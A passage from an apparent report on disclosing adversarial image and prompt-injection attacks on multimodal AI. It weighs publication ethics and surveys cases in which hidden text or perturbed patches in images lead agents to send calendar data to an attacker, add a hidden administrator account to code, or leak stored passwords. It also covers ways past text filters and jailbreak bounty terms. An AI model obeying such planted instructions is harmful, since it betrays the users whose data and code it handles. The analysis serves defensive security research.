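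Secrecy also gives people false confidence. A company choosing between two models can't account for a weakness it doesn't know about, and it may give an assistant access to customers' data because nobody has publicly shown how to abuse that access. Security researchers have largely rejected "security through obscurity" for this reason, and because secrets tend to leak. Openness also helps researchers find mistakes in the attacks themselves, as happened with the faulty 2018 attack on stochastic activation pruning.

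### The case for restraint

Running a published attack method on a multimodal model takes some programming skill, a data-centre processor and the patience to get research code working. A finished universal image therefore helps the many people who would like to harass someone or get instructions for a crime from a chatbot but couldn't run the method themselves.

Publishing an attack helps defenders only if they can act on it. If no fix exists, or the fix reaches few users, the attack may keep working for as long as people run the old copies. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes a precedent from physical security. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The researcher acknowledged that there was no simple and completely effective remedy short of giving up master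 keys. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible, but the researcher came from computer security and was used to disclosure leading to repairs.

The argument that somebody else will publish the attack anyway is weaker than it sounds. Shevlane and Dafoe reject it because every researcher could use the same argument. They ask instead what decision researchers would want their whole field to make. Small contributions add up, as the *Claudini* agents showed when they did far better with a library of published attacks than with one.

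Lent and colleagues cite a finding by the security company Rapid7 that attackers had used more than half of widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure. They use it to explain why overworked defenders need researchers' help. The finding supports restraint at least as well, because a defender with no patch to install gains little from learning about a flaw on the same day as the attackers.

### When publication helps defenders more

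Shevlane and Dafoe wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first withheld the larger versions because it feared misuse, and called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt and published a version of the model to show that the delay was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, objected that researchers who find software flaws often wait only about a month before disclosing them.

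Both sides had borrowed their ideas from software security, and Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that these ideas applied. A software company may be able to write a patch in a month, but society may not be able to prepare for machine-written propaganda in a month, or in any other period. They proposed comparing how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders.

The table lists their main questions. The middle column largely follows their account of software flaws, and the right column applies the same questions to the attacks discussed here.

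| Question | Ordinary software flaw | Adversarial image for an open model |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it anyway? | Often, because flaws are plentiful and easier to find than scientific results | Skilled attackers would, because the method is public |
| Who can use it once it is public? | Almost anyone, if working attack code comes with it | Programmers, if only the method is public; almost anyone, if finished images are |
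| Would defenders know anyway? | Often not, because a system may have many hidden flaws | They know the general weakness, but perhaps not that a particular defence fails |
| Is there an effective fix? | Usually a patch within weeks, which removes the flaw | A retrained encoder, which reduces the weakness |
| Does the fix reach users? | Often automatically | Only when each deployer installs it |

Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". The zone depends on what the researcher releases. A new idea mainly helps experts who had nearly found it themselves, whereas code mainly helps less capable people, since experts could write their own from the paper. A finished adversarial image extends the zone to people with almost no skill.

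Shevlane and Dafoe conclude tentatively that a significant fraction of AI publications help attackers more than they help defenders. Their main reason concerns AI that exploits social habits, as when criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. People can't easily stop recognising each other by voice. This reason applies poorly to adversarial images, which exploit software that its makers can at least try to improve. But their emphasis on whether a fix exists and how quickly it spreads still applies.

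They also count only effects on security. Open publication helps science advance and lets outsiders see what laboratories are doing, so an attack paper could be worth publishing even if it helped attackers somewhat more than defenders.

### A hypothetical model with slow updates

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 deployers use an open model in assistants that read strangers' images, and a researcher finds an image attack that makes the assistants leak private data. The model's publisher has a new version that stops the attack. Ten criminal groups can work out the attack by themselves. Each group manages one successful attack a month while all 10,000 deployers are vulnerable, and proportionally fewer as deployers switch to the new version.

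If *A* groups have the attack, and a share *u* of the remaining vulnerable deployers switches each month, the expected number of successful attacks over two years is

$$A\sum_{t=0}^{23}(1-u)^t = A\,\frac{1-(1-u)^{24}}{u}$$

Publishing the attack raises *u*, because deployers learn why they should switch, but it also raises *A*. Releasing code raises both a little further, since deployers can use it to test their own copies. In the last column, no fix exists, so nobody can switch and the total is 24 × *A*.

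| What the researcher releases | Groups with the attack | Deployers switching each month | Attacks in two years | Attacks if no fix exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, after telling the publisher | 10 | 2% | 192 | 240 |
| Method | 12 | 8% | 130 | 288 |
| Method and code | 20 | 10% | 184 | 480 |
| Method, code and finished images | 60 | 10% | 552 | 1,440 |

With these numbers, publishing the method prevents about a third of the attacks that would happen if the researcher stayed silent. Adding the code cancels almost all of that gain, and would lead to more attacks than silence if it equipped 25 groups instead of 20. Releasing finished images nearly triples the number of attacks. If no fix exists, every release makes things worse unless deployers protect themselves in some other way.

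Suppose the publisher needs three months to train the new version, whether or not the attack is public. Publishing at the start of those months rather than at the end would cause 6 extra attacks with the method alone, 30 with the code and 150 with the images. A notice period is therefore worth having. But over the two years after the fix, releasing the images would still cause 368 more attacks than releasing only the method and code, so waiting doesn't make the images safe to release.

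Automatic updates would reduce the advantage of silence. If 90 per cent of the remaining deployers switched every month, silence would lead to 11 attacks and releasing everything to 67. The difference would shrink from 360 attacks to 56, which a researcher might reasonably accept for the sake of better science.

With other numbers, releasing the code or releasing nothing could be the better choice. The example also leaves out the benefit to later models, whose designers could use the published attack to test their defences. In practice, a researcher would have to estimate how many deployers would heed a warning and how many attackers couldn't carry out the attack without help. Shevlane and Dafoe identify both as important but don't measure either.

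### What the 2025 guidance recommends

Lent and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on the security of language software, most of them about attacking or defending text models. They found no discussion of ethics in 41 of the papers. None of the 80 reported coordinated disclosure, and 36 per cent offered no usable code, including those with broken links or empty repositories.

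The absence of disclosure can have innocent explanations. Lent and colleagues searched the papers for statements about disclosure, so they would have missed a team that notified a company without saying so in its paper. Many of the papers also attacked old models, such as Google's BERT from 2018, or small models that the researchers had trained themselves. Researchers who attacked their own models had nobody to notify. But papers on newer commercial models didn't report any disclosure either.

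The researchers in the sample disagreed about whether their work could do harm. Some wrote that nobody could misuse their defences, while another team warned that attackers might study its defence to evade it. The second view fits the history of image defences better.

Lent and colleagues recommend planning for harm before the experiments begin, instead of adding an ethics statement afterwards. They praise one team that tested whether an attacker could recover private data from a model by planting invented records in the training data, so that the attack would expose no real person. They advise contacting the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication and reporting in the paper that this was done. For open models, they recommend a "best-effort" attempt to alert the publisher or the platform that hosts the weights.

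Their suggested channels include emailing the model's authors and opening an issue on GitHub or Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models. Anyone can usually read an issue on these sites, so a researcher who describes a working attack there has published it. It would be safer to write privately first, or to post only a request for a security contact.

The guidance also favours releasing a program that demonstrates the attack "when appropriate", so that defenders don't have to write their own. Researchers who withhold the program should explain why and ask themselves whether they should publish the attack at all. Publishing can still be right because, as in the hypothetical, describing the method can do good even when releasing the code would not, provided that deployers can act on the warning.

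### Four decisions about release

Liu and Lao released almost everything from *VisInject*, including 21 universal images, 147 altered photographs, their code, a demo and all 6,615 pairs of answers. They also included the stored judgements of the language model that scored the answers, so others can check the published figures without paying to repeat the scoring. People downloaded the collection about 300 times in its first month.

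Publishing this attack was fairly easy to justify. It combined two methods that other teams had already published, and one of those teams had also released the trained network that generates the noise. The finished images almost never made a model repeat the attacker's phrase. They did disrupt many answers, but anyone who wanted to do that could already have used older tools. Publication would have been much harder to defend if the images had worked as well as those of Bailey and colleagues.

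*A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) presents PAST2HARM, an attack that uses reworded text rather than adversarial images to make image generators produce pictures they should refuse to make. Mukhopadhyay notified the safety teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Stability AI before submitting the paper but could not confirm that any of them had fixed the problem. Only vetted researchers who sign an agreement can get the complete set of pictures.

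Mukhopadhyay withheld most of the harmful pictures but released the code and all the prompts that produce them. Withholding the pictures spares readers disturbing material and limits the spread of forged documents, but it does little to hinder an attacker, because anyone with access to a vulnerable generator can make more. The attack succeeded every time on one of the three targets, Stable Diffusion XL. Because that model is open, notifying Stability AI could not protect the copies already in use.

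Mukhopadhyay offers no defence, arguing that an untested one would make the problem look solved. This is a respectable position, given how many tested defences have failed, but it means that publication helps defenders only if somebody else finds a remedy.

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) reports text attacks on three closed models, with four successes in 15 conversations. Owiredu-Ashley withheld the successful prompts, reasoning that their exact wording could help attackers without adding much to the research, but offered them to researchers on request. Owiredu-Ashley did not notify the vendors, because the attacks used familiar pretexts, such as claiming an academic purpose, and revealed no new technical flaw.

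The argument against notifying vendors is strongest when they would learn nothing from it. Here each vendor could have learned which wording got past its current model, information that Owiredu-Ashley considered too useful to print. Sending three emails would have taken little effort. The paper also lists as a release a 70-billion-parameter language model retrained to write attacks without refusing. If strangers can download that model, it probably helps them more than four prompts would.

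In February 2026, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues described an attack on two companies' closed products in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*. Before publishing, they gave at least six weeks' notice and had experienced engineers try to rebuild the attack from the paper, to confirm that this took substantial further work. They also withheld their code and attack strings. Anyone who repeats the rebuilding test should include AI agents among the testers. The test would reveal little about a standard image attack on an undefended open model, because the method is already public.

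### The Florida attack on BLIP-2

In June 2026 Florida International University publicised an image attack on BLIP-2, an open model published by Salesforce. In the university's article, *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards*, Zimmerman (2026) warned that a picture of a panda could act as "a skeleton key" for a business's AI agent. The article said that the altered images had nearly doubled the number of harmful responses. It advised businesses to limit the sensitive information they give AI systems, restrict who can use them and check their security before deployment.

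The research was nine months old by then. In *JaiLIP*, Mia and Amini (2025) had optimised an image to make a model more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences, as Qi and colleagues did in 2023, but they replaced the fixed limit on how much the image could change with a penalty for changing it. An automatic detector flagged 69.2 per cent of BLIP-2's outputs for at least one kind of toxicity when the model was given the optimised image, compared with 33.7 per cent for an ordinary picture.

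Attackers could already achieve most of that increase. When Mia and Amini ran the older kind of attack on BLIP-2 with a budget of 32/255, the detector flagged 64.0 per cent of outputs. The new method beat the older attack by about 5 percentage points on BLIP-2 and by 9 on MiniGPT-4. Their own measurements cast doubt on their description of the altered picture as imperceptibly different from the original. On a scale where 1 means two pictures are identical in structure, the new method's picture scored 0.474, while the older attack's scored 0.598 at a budget of 16/255.

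Mia and Amini also asked 150 questions about transport and had GPT-5 judge the answers. The share of BLIP-2's answers it counted as jailbroken rose from 30.0 per cent with an ordinary picture to 75.3 per cent with an altered one. One question printed in their paper was about rolling through stop signs without getting caught. BLIP-2 repeated most of the question, rather than refusing, when shown the ordinary picture. With the altered picture it produced a list of steps, which included coming to a complete stop. The altered picture made the model more forthcoming, but this example doesn't support the publicity's suggestion that it overcame a safeguard.

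The paper describes the method and its main settings, but it has no ethics statement or link to code, and it doesn't mention notifying the publisher of either model. Zimmerman doesn't mention any notice either. The lack of notice probably did little harm to Salesforce, since the attack was only slightly better than one that had been public for two years. Still, a short private message would have met the best-effort standard that Lent and colleagues recommend, and it might have led to a warning on the model's download page.

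The publicity also gave small businesses little they could act on. It described models of the kind they use as vulnerable, but named no business product that runs on BLIP-2 and no safer version to install. Shevlane and Dafoe criticise the idea that researchers can simply "warn society" when people have no good way to act on the warning. The general advice to restrict access and protect sensitive data is sound, but a business can't tell whether this research concerns it without knowing which model its supplier uses.

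Zimmerman also reports the team's view that finding more vulnerabilities helps AI learn to repair them sooner, but downloaded copies of BLIP-2 don't learn from these discoveries, so someone has to design a fix. The fix that Mia and Amini discuss most fully would randomly drop words from the user's text and check whether the system still reached the same decision. That idea comes from work on text jailbreaks and would leave an adversarial image unchanged. Their other suggestion, checking each answer for toxicity before showing it, is more promising, but they tested neither.

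### Where ethics rules and open-science rules collide

Researchers who present an attack at a leading conference may be expected both to address its possible harms and to share their code. NeurIPS 2025 required authors to complete a checklist covering harmful uses, safeguards for releasing risky data or models, and access to code. Authors could answer no to the code question if they gave a reason. ICML required a statement on the wider impact of the work but let authors use a stock sentence where nothing needed special attention. USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, went further on both ethics and sharing. It required a discussion of ethics and expected authors to share their data and programs by default and explain anything they withheld. All three conferences revise their rules from year to year.

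These demands are compatible for most papers, but they conflict when a paper reports adversarial images, because the images are both the evidence for the claim and the means of attack. Rerunning the code will produce different images that may work better or worse, so other scientists can check a success rate most directly by running the finished images on the same model, but a careful researcher has the most reason to withhold those images.

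An exception for harmful material avoids a direct contradiction but lets authors decide what counts as harmful, and they have an interest in the answer. A team can cite ethics to avoid scrutiny of a weak result, or cite open science to justify a release that brings it attention. If reviewers receive the images and code in confidence, they can better judge whether the material is harmful and can confirm that the attack works without making it public.

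Lent and colleagues describe another thought experiment, in which an engineer reviews an anonymous paper and finds that it reveals a severe flaw in software made by the engineer's employer. Warning the employer would protect users but break the confidentiality promised to the authors. Lent and colleagues point out that the engineer would probably never face this choice if the authors had planned from the start to notify the company. For an open model, the equivalent is to write to the publisher and the main hosting site before submitting the paper.

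After publication, authors can share the images with researchers who identify themselves and explain what they want to test. This makes casual misuse harder, but replication then depends on whether the authors reply and whom they trust. Mukhopadhyay acknowledges that such limits make it harder for outsiders to audit the results. A conference or another lasting institution could hold the images instead and apply the same conditions to everyone who asks, including the authors' critics.

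## Image attacks on deployed products and how vendors responded

Someone who finds an image attack on a commercial product can report it to the vendor, which can change the product for all its users. In 2025 and 2026, security firms and academic groups demonstrated several such attacks. In most of them, the researchers wrote an instruction that the model could read and hid it from people. These attacks needed neither a gradient nor transfer from another model.

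### Text that appears when the picture shrinks

AI products often shrink large pictures before passing them to the model. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits on 21 August 2025, describes pictures that look harmless at full size but show a written instruction once shrunk. According to Open Source For You's *Trail Of Bits Launches Anamorpher*, Kikimora Morozova and Suha Sabi Hussain of Trail of Bits developed the attack from a 2020 paper by researchers at TU Braunschweig.

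The simplest way to shrink a picture is to keep one pixel from each group. Shrinking to a quarter of the original width and height this way discards 15 of every 16 pixels, so the picture the model receives can differ greatly from the original. Other methods blend neighbouring pixels but weight some more heavily than others, which an attacker can also exploit.

The attacker has to know how the product shrinks pictures, but doesn't need the model's weights. Trail of Bits identified each product's method by sending it test patterns. The shrunken picture contains ordinary legible text, so any model that reads text well could follow it. The attack therefore avoids the main obstacle for jailbreak images, which is that they rarely work on models they weren't built on.

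The most serious demonstration was on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant for developers. When a user gave it a prepared picture, the hidden instruction made it send data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker's email address through Zapier, a service that connects applications. The user never saw the shrunken picture and did not have to approve the action.

Trail of Bits also got the attack to work on the Gemini website, the Gemini programming interface, Vertex AI Studio (Google's workbench for developers), Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI agent from another company. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture while the model received the small one. The post gives no success rates, and the calendar theft is the only data theft it describes in detail. According to the abstract of a later talk, Black Hat Europe's *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against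 Production AI Systems* (2025), the attack triggered unauthorised tool use on Google's products and Genspark.

### Whose vulnerability it was

Gemini CLI sent the calendar data without asking because Trail of Bits had connected it to Zapier using Zapier's default configuration, which marks the connection as trusted and approves every action automatically. Most people use defaults, so the researchers had not created an artificial weakness, though Google could fairly object that the theft depended on a setting that switched off a safeguard. The setting doesn't explain why Vertex AI Studio showed its users a different picture from the one the model received. Google was responsible for that mismatch, whatever permissions the user had granted.

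Trail of Bits lists the attack in its catalogue of past work as a "disclosure" concerning Google Gemini, Vertex AI and Genspark. The label suggests that Trail of Bits told the companies, but it doesn't say in the catalogue entry or the post when it did so, what they replied or whether they changed anything.

The omission matters because Trail of Bits released an open-source tool, Anamorpher, with the post. It makes attack images for the three most common shrinking methods and has a graphical interface, so using it takes much less skill than working from the 2020 paper. An attacker would still have to find out which method a product used, but the Black Hat session would teach that too, according to its abstract.

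There is a good defensive reason for the tool. Trail of Bits believed the problem extended far beyond the products it had tested, and it could not have notified every company that shrinks pictures. Software libraries implement the same shrinking method differently, so a developer can find out whether a product is vulnerable more reliably by testing it than by reading a description.

This justifies releasing the tool eventually, but not necessarily on the same day as a list of products the attack had worked on. Google and Genspark run most of those products on their own servers and could have changed them centrally. If they had already done so, the release did their users little harm. Otherwise, a delay of a few weeks would have protected those users without keeping the tool from other developers for long.

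### Image patches that steer a computer

The second case uses an adversarial perturbation instead of hidden text. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attacked agents that operate a computer by taking screenshots and issuing mouse and keyboard commands. They altered a patch covering about a seventh of the screen, either in the desktop background or in a picture posted on the social network Bluesky. They intended the patch to make the agent write a short program that would open a pornographic website or fill the computer with junk data.

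The researchers tested agents built on Meta's open Llama 3.2 models in Windows Agent Arena, a Microsoft test environment. They did not test a commercial product, but their set-up was much closer to one than the imaginary email assistant in the 2023 work on image hijacks.

A patch optimised for one request and one screenshot worked every time on that pair but never on a new screenshot. The researchers then optimised patches over 144 combinations of 12 requests and 12 screenshots, which took 20,000 to 28,000 steps. The table gives the range of success rates across these patches. A model's "temperature" sets how randomly it chooses words, and at zero it always picks the most likely word.

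| What the agent faced | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and screens used to make the patch | 100% | 90–93% |
| New requests and new screens | 100% | 75–90% |
| New requests and screens, and different software for locating buttons and text | 40–98% | 24–71% |
| New screens reached after several steps of a new task | 42–67% | 38–45% |

The test was strict, since an attempt counted as a success only if the agent wrote the attacker's program exactly, but the other conditions favoured the attacker. The patch was always either in the centre of the desktop, with no icons covering it, or in the first post of the feed. Bailey and colleagues had found that patches worked much less well when their position varied.

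Aichberger and colleagues also made one patch that worked on three Llama models, succeeding at least 92 per cent of the time. It failed on a fourth model, even though one of the three was a retrained version of that model. An attacker therefore has to know which model an agent uses and have its weights, so this method currently can't be used against agents built on secret models.

The paper argues that if agents had hundreds of millions of users, a success rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of computers. This is true only if nearly all of those users' agents come across such a patch. The paper also predicts a "computer worm", in which a hijacked agent would repost the patch for other agents to find. It calls this a first demonstration, but neither of the two programs in the experiments reposts anything.

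The paper's impact statement doesn't mention notifying Meta or Microsoft. It advises people to avoid such agents for now or to run them only in tightly controlled environments, such as a virtual machine (a simulated computer isolated from the real one) that holds no sensitive data. This advice is more useful than most warnings about open models because users can follow it without waiting for a new version.

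### The coding assistants of July 2026

Two reports in July 2026 concerned AI coding assistants. The first came from DeepKeep, which sells security for AI systems. Davison (2026) reports in *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* that DeepKeep hid instructions in pictures stored in a public code repository, for example as white text on a white background. In one test, a developer asked for a basic information page on a website. The model also added a login system with an administrator account for the attacker, without mentioning it.

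DeepKeep named the attack InkJect and tested it on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Mini and on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5. In *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ*, a Russian news report based on DeepKeep's own post, Antipov (2026) says that all four models followed the hidden instructions, though they would have refused the same commands as ordinary text. Davison says that success rates varied between models but gives no figures.

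DeepKeep told OpenAI and Anthropic about InkJect, in advance according to Antipov. Neither article reports a reply or a fix. Trail of Bits had used hidden text in images to control assistants almost a year earlier, so Davison overstates InkJect's novelty in calling it a "new class" of vulnerability. DeepKeep's more useful finding, if it holds up, is that models follow instructions in an image that they would refuse in text.

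The second report came from the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri-Kansas City, which published an attack named Ghostcommit on 11 July. An outsider proposes a change to a software project, adding a picture and a text file that tells coding assistants to follow the instructions in the picture. Nothing happens until a developer accepts the change and later asks an assistant for unrelated work. According to Hyrax's *Ghostcommit* (2026), the assistant then reads the picture, opens the file where the project keeps its passwords and keys, and copies the contents into the new code as a list of numbers.

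NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* quotes the researchers as writing, "Nobody looks at images". Code changes often go unreviewed too. ThreatCluster's *AI Code Reviewers Exploited by Image-Based Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) cites a survey in which 73 per cent of the changes accepted into active projects had received no substantive review from a person or a program.

The software around the model, known as the harness, affected whether the attack worked. It decides which files the model loads and which rules it gets. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) reports that the same Claude Sonnet model leaked the passwords in the coding tools Cursor and Antigravity but refused in Anthropic's own tool, Claude Code. Claude Code refused with every model the researchers tried. Malwarebytes concludes that the tool and its permissions matter more than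 the model.

The comparison shows that naming the model isn't enough to describe a test. Neither Davison nor Antipov says which tools DeepKeep used, so its results for Claude may not apply to every product that runs Claude. But in Claude Code, Sonnet read the instruction and declined to follow it, saying that taking the passwords was inappropriate. The harness had apparently influenced the model's judgement, which is different from blocking access to the file. A differently worded instruction might have changed that judgement, and Malwarebytes doesn't mention trying one.

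Malwarebytes doesn't say whether the ASSET group told the makers of Cursor and Antigravity before publishing. The group put its demonstration in a public repository. Anyone with basic skills can add text to an image, so withholding the files would have given little protection.

### Bugs in the pipeline and weaknesses in the model

One of the two flaws behind the image-scaling attack is that the product shrinks the picture without showing the user the result. This is an ordinary software bug in the steps between the upload and the model. Trail of Bits recommends not shrinking pictures at all and limiting the size of uploads instead. A company could do this without retraining the model, and the attack would stop working for everyone who used the product. Trail of Bits advises against searching for the safest shrinking method, since attacks aren't restricted to the three methods it studied.

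The second flaw is that the model treats text in a stranger's picture as an instruction from its user. This flaw remains after the company fixes the first. An attacker who can no longer hide the text by shrinking it can use white text on a white background instead. Jain and colleagues trace this kind of attack to the models' ability to follow instructions, which is also what makes them useful. A developer can train a model to follow such text less often, but can't fix the flaw by correcting a single line of code.

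Companies sometimes try to fix the second flaw in the pipeline by extracting any text from a picture and checking it for suspicious commands. DeepKeep got around such filters by distorting the text so that the extraction software failed but the model could still read it. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks AI systems to test them, used picture puzzles, which contain no words for a filter to find. In one, a printer, a waving person and a globe stood for the programming exercise "print hello world".

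The division affects who takes responsibility. A company can repair its own pipeline, but products from many companies share the second flaw. Willison's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* quotes a similar view from the browser maker Brave, which found hidden instructions that worked on Perplexity's Comet and other AI browsers and called the problem "a systemic challenge facing the entire category".

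Trail of Bits, Davison, Antipov and Malwarebytes don't say which of these attacks the vendors accepted as security bugs and which they attributed to model behavior. On technical grounds, the mismatch in Vertex AI Studio is the strongest candidate for a bug, because Google could have reproduced it every time and fixed it without changing the model. DeepKeep's result is the weakest, because the product passed on the image correctly and the model made a bad decision about it. Ghostcommit falls in between, because the model also made a bad decision there, but Cursor and Antigravity had let it read the password file for a task that didn't require it.

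### Which protections would have helped

Trail of Bits, Malwarebytes and Antipov recommend measures that limit the damage when an attack fools a model, but report no tests of them. The table shows the expected effect of three common measures on each of the four attacks, based on how the attack works.

| Attack | Show the user what the model sees | Ask before each risky action | Limit the agent's permissions |
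|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar theft through Gemini CLI | Helps if the user looks | Helps if the user reads the request | Helps if the agent can't send data out |
| InkJect's extra administrator account | No help, because the text stays invisible | Helps only if creating an account counts as risky | Little help, because the agent has to write code |
| Ghostcommit | Little help, because the agent opens the picture itself | Helps if opening the password file counts as risky | Helps if the agent can't open that file |
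| Image patches | No help, because the change is subtle | Helps if the user notices an odd command | Contains the damage, for example in a virtual machine |

Showing users a preview of the image as the model receives it is the right remedy for image-scaling attacks, and Trail of Bits recommends one even in command-line tools. A preview does little against the other attacks, because an agent working through a repository may open hundreds of images with nobody watching, and white text on a white background is still invisible in a preview.

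Trail of Bits thinks the strongest defence is to design systems so that text in an image can't start a sensitive action without the user's explicit consent. This would have stopped the theft of calendar data however the attacker had hidden the text. But users tire of approving every action, which is presumably why Zapier's default configuration didn't ask for approval.

Aichberger and colleagues suggest giving the job to a program instead. It would compare the agent's next action with the user's original request and would never process the screenshot, so an adversarial image couldn't fool it directly. This should work well when the action is clearly unrelated to the request, as when an agent asked to summarise a news feed opens a pornographic website. It would work less well if the user asked the agent to reply to whatever was on the screen, because the program couldn't distinguish a proper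 reply from the attacker's without processing the screenshot too.

Limiting permissions is the most dependable of the three because it works even when no person or program recognises the attack. A coding assistant that can't open the password file can't leak it, whatever instructions an image contains. Malwarebytes accordingly puts restricting access to secrets first in its advice, ahead of inspecting attachments and monitoring what agents do. Sensible permission limits would not have prevented InkJect, however, because the attacker wanted the assistant to write code, which was its intended task. The developer's remaining protection was to read the code before using it.

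## Reporting channels, severity scales and legal protection

Over about thirty years, software vendors and the people who find flaws in their products have worked out how to report and repair those flaws, but their system only partly fits AI models.

### How a software flaw gets reported and fixed

Suppose a researcher finds that a malformed file makes a photo viewer run an attacker's program. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the vendor first. If the vendor doesn't reply, or if other companies use the same faulty code, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can look for other affected vendors and pass the report on. The agreed delay before publication, called the embargo, is commonly ninety days.

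The flaw also gets a public number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which dates from 1999. MITRE, an American non-profit, manages the catalogue and settles disputes, while authorised organisations issue numbers within their own areas. A full entry lists the affected products, the type of weakness and a severity score. A hospital administrator, for example, can use the entry to check whether the hospital runs a vulnerable version.

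*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) explains why AI models fit badly into the system for reporting software flaws. A photo viewer should never run a stranger's program, so one example of it doing so proves there is a flaw. But everyone expects a model to make some mistakes, so a report that a spam filter missed one email is of little use, while an easy method of getting past the filter is worth reporting. Companies also update hosted models without showing users a version number, and outsiders can't reproduce a problem once the company has fixed it.

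Cattell and colleagues could name only two CVE entries for machine-learning systems. Researchers who bypassed Cylance's malware detector received a notice from CERT/CC but no CVE number.

Cattell and colleagues want vendors and reviewers to separate real flaws from ordinary errors by checking that a report doesn't rest on a biased sample. That test makes sense for a claim that a hiring model discriminates, but would be wrong for an adversarial image. If a model errs on one picture in a million and an attacker can compute that picture, the attacker can make the model err every time. A useful report would give the attack's success rate, the perturbation budget and the exact model.

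### CERT/CC's notice about a whole class of models

In March 2020, CERT/CC published a notice that treated adversarial inputs as a vulnerability in an algorithm rather than in a product. Householder and three co-authors wrote that attackers can always fool a classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method, if they can interact with it. Slightly simplified, their definition says that for a network *f* with trained weights θ̂ and a picture *x* with label *y*, an attacker can find another picture *x′* such that

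$$\|x-x'\| < \varepsilon, \qquad f(\hat\theta, x) = y, \qquad f(\hat\theta, x') = y' \neq y$$

If an "arbitrary" ε means "however small", the claim is too strong, because a picture that isn't exactly on the border between two labels keeps its label under small enough changes. For the budgets attackers normally use, the claim fits the record of undefended classifiers well.

The CERT/CC notice lacks much of what a normal notice contains. CERT/CC notified no vendors, because the notice doesn't describe a particular product. The severity score is 0, but the ratings used to calculate it are blank, so the zero doesn't mean the flaw is harmless. CERT/CC knew of no "specific practical solution", but it recommended adversarial training, which makes attacks harder but not impossible, along with the usual layers of protection around any software.

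CERT/CC also warned that cleaning the input or hiding the gradient doesn't work against an attacker who knows about the defense, which was the main lesson of the 2018 break. Four years later, Cattell and colleagues still wrote that people often consider adversarial examples low priority and that JPEG compression can defeat them. Compression works only against attackers who haven't prepared for it.

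The notice recorded the problem with an organisation that software companies take seriously, but it didn't help administrators find out whether a particular product was vulnerable. Its formal definition covers only classifiers, not models that write sentences or operate tools.

### What companies accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. Of these companies, 36 per cent had no public channel for reporting any kind of vulnerability, and 18 per cent mentioned AI-specific flaws. Only five policies mentioned adversarial examples, and four of those put them in scope. Prompt injection was in scope in ten of the fourteen policies that mentioned it, and jailbreaks in three of eleven.

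Companies that excluded some AI flaws most often said that the flaws had no demonstrated impact on security or that the model was behaving as expected. Five objected that reporters couldn't reproduce such problems reliably. That objection is weaker for adversarial images, because a researcher can send the finished file and the company can run it on the same model repeatedly.

Google (2023) published unusually specific criteria for rewards. An adversarial perturbation qualified if an attacker could use it to reliably fool a security control and benefit from doing so. A wrong answer with no convincing route to harm did not qualify. Google excluded jailbreaks in a user's own session but included hidden instructions that change a victim's account. Under these rules, an image that makes a chatbot insult its user would earn nothing, while one that makes an assistant alter somebody's files could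 earn a reward.

*How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a reward programme for Google's AI products in October 2025. The programme pays up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, jailbreaks and prompt injections are out of scope, but attacks that leak private data without the user's approval are in scope. Google therefore seems to judge a report by the harm the attack does to other people rather than by the technique used.

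Disclosure works less well for jailbreaks than for most other flaws. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026) described the routes open to someone who had found a jailbreak. In the table, "weapons" means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Company | Route for reporting a jailbreak | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty for jailbreaks that help with weapons | By application; secrecy covers all prompts, answers and findings |
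| Anthropic | Bounty for jailbreaks that help with weapons | By application; no disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic | Cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Open to anyone, unpaid; publication after agreeing the timing |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal form in the product | No way to describe the method, and no promise of a reply |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | A safety email address | Excluded from the bounty |
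| Meta | None named | Excluded from the disclosure programme |

The secrecy terms of the two weapons bounties have no end date, unlike an embargo. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that a researcher whose jailbreak works on several companies' models may not be free to warn the other companies. The companies also grade the reports themselves, often by criteria they don't publish, and they have an interest in calling a finding minor. Some may prefer not to acknowledge a report, because a written record of a known danger could help people who later sue them.

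Barton-Cooper and Gleave are not neutral. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several of these developers, and Barton-Cooper once sent SpaceXAI evidence of a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon and got only an automatic reply. But they quote the secrecy terms directly, and their main proposals are modest. They propose that secrecy cover harmful answers and complete prompts, and that researchers be free to describe the work in general terms after a fix or a deadline. They also want companies to publish their grading criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. Later, an outside organisation modelled on CERT/CC could receive the reports, grade them and notify every affected company.

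### Google's objection to disclosure programmes

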